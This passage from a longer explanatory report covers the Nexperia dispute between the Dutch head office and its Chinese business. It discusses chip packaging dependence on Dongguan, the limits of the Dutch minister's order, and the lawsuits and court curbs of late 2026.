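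The Malaysian and Philippine plants kept working as usual. If they packaged the other 30 percent, however, they would have had to raise their output to

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 times

its previous level to replace Dongguan completely. The European fabs could go on making wafers in the meantime, but a carmaker can't use a chip that nobody has packaged.

The order could not solve this problem. After China imposed its export measure, Nexperia's Chinese business began operating independently, and the Dutch holding company lost control of packaging there. The minister could formally protect Nexperia's factories anywhere in the world, but he had to rely on a head office that the company's Chinese managers no longer obeyed. Even if they had obeyed, they would have needed a Chinese licence to ship the chips.

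Karremans argued that the European fabs were still worth protecting because the packaging plants needed their wafers. Without his order, he said, Europe would have lost the fabs and become wholly dependent on other countries. His argument is sound but incomplete, because wafers give Europe leverage only if the packaging plants run out of them before carmakers run out of chips. The carmakers had little time. Some later bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipped them to the Chinese business themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

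The Chinese business also began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reported that by March 2026 it had made small batches of transistors on 12-inch wafers. By September, according to Yicai Global, it had resumed operations at Dongguan. In December 2025, Dassen had asked whether China would learn from the dispute to do without European wafers. Karremans answered that this would have happened sooner without the order, since Zhang was already moving the technology. He may be right, but European wafers now give Europe less leverage than they did in 2025.

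Because the chips are cheap, larger stocks would have been an inexpensive precaution. As an invented example, suppose a car needs 500 chips at 5 cents each, and a factory makes 1,000 cars a day. A 90-day stock would cost $2.25 million. If each car sells for $30,000, a one-day stoppage would delay $30 million in sales. With a difference that large, storing chips would be worthwhile even if they were much more expensive.

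An American fab that sent its wafers to China for packaging would have the same weakness, whatever grants or rated orders supported it.

### The dispute in late 2026

Nexperia remained divided in the autumn of 2026. In October its Dutch head office said it had received no substantive response to its requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026)).

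Wingtech and Nexperia are also claiming damages from each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out the Dutch measures or helping to enforce them, according to the state-run China Daily (Zhang (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion. It accuses them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

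In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its management (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia were meanwhile preparing to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the officials denied planning to break up the company, while Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations.

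The minister's order could last at most a year. It expired at the end of September 2026 unless the government renewed it or its suspension paused the one-year limit. The Affiliates Rule is due to return in January 2027. Nexperia could escape the rule if Wingtech's share fell below 50% and other listed companies' stakes did not bring the total back up to that threshold. If Wingtech sold only a minority stake, Nexperia might still face the same American restrictions that Dutch officials were trying to avoid in 2025.
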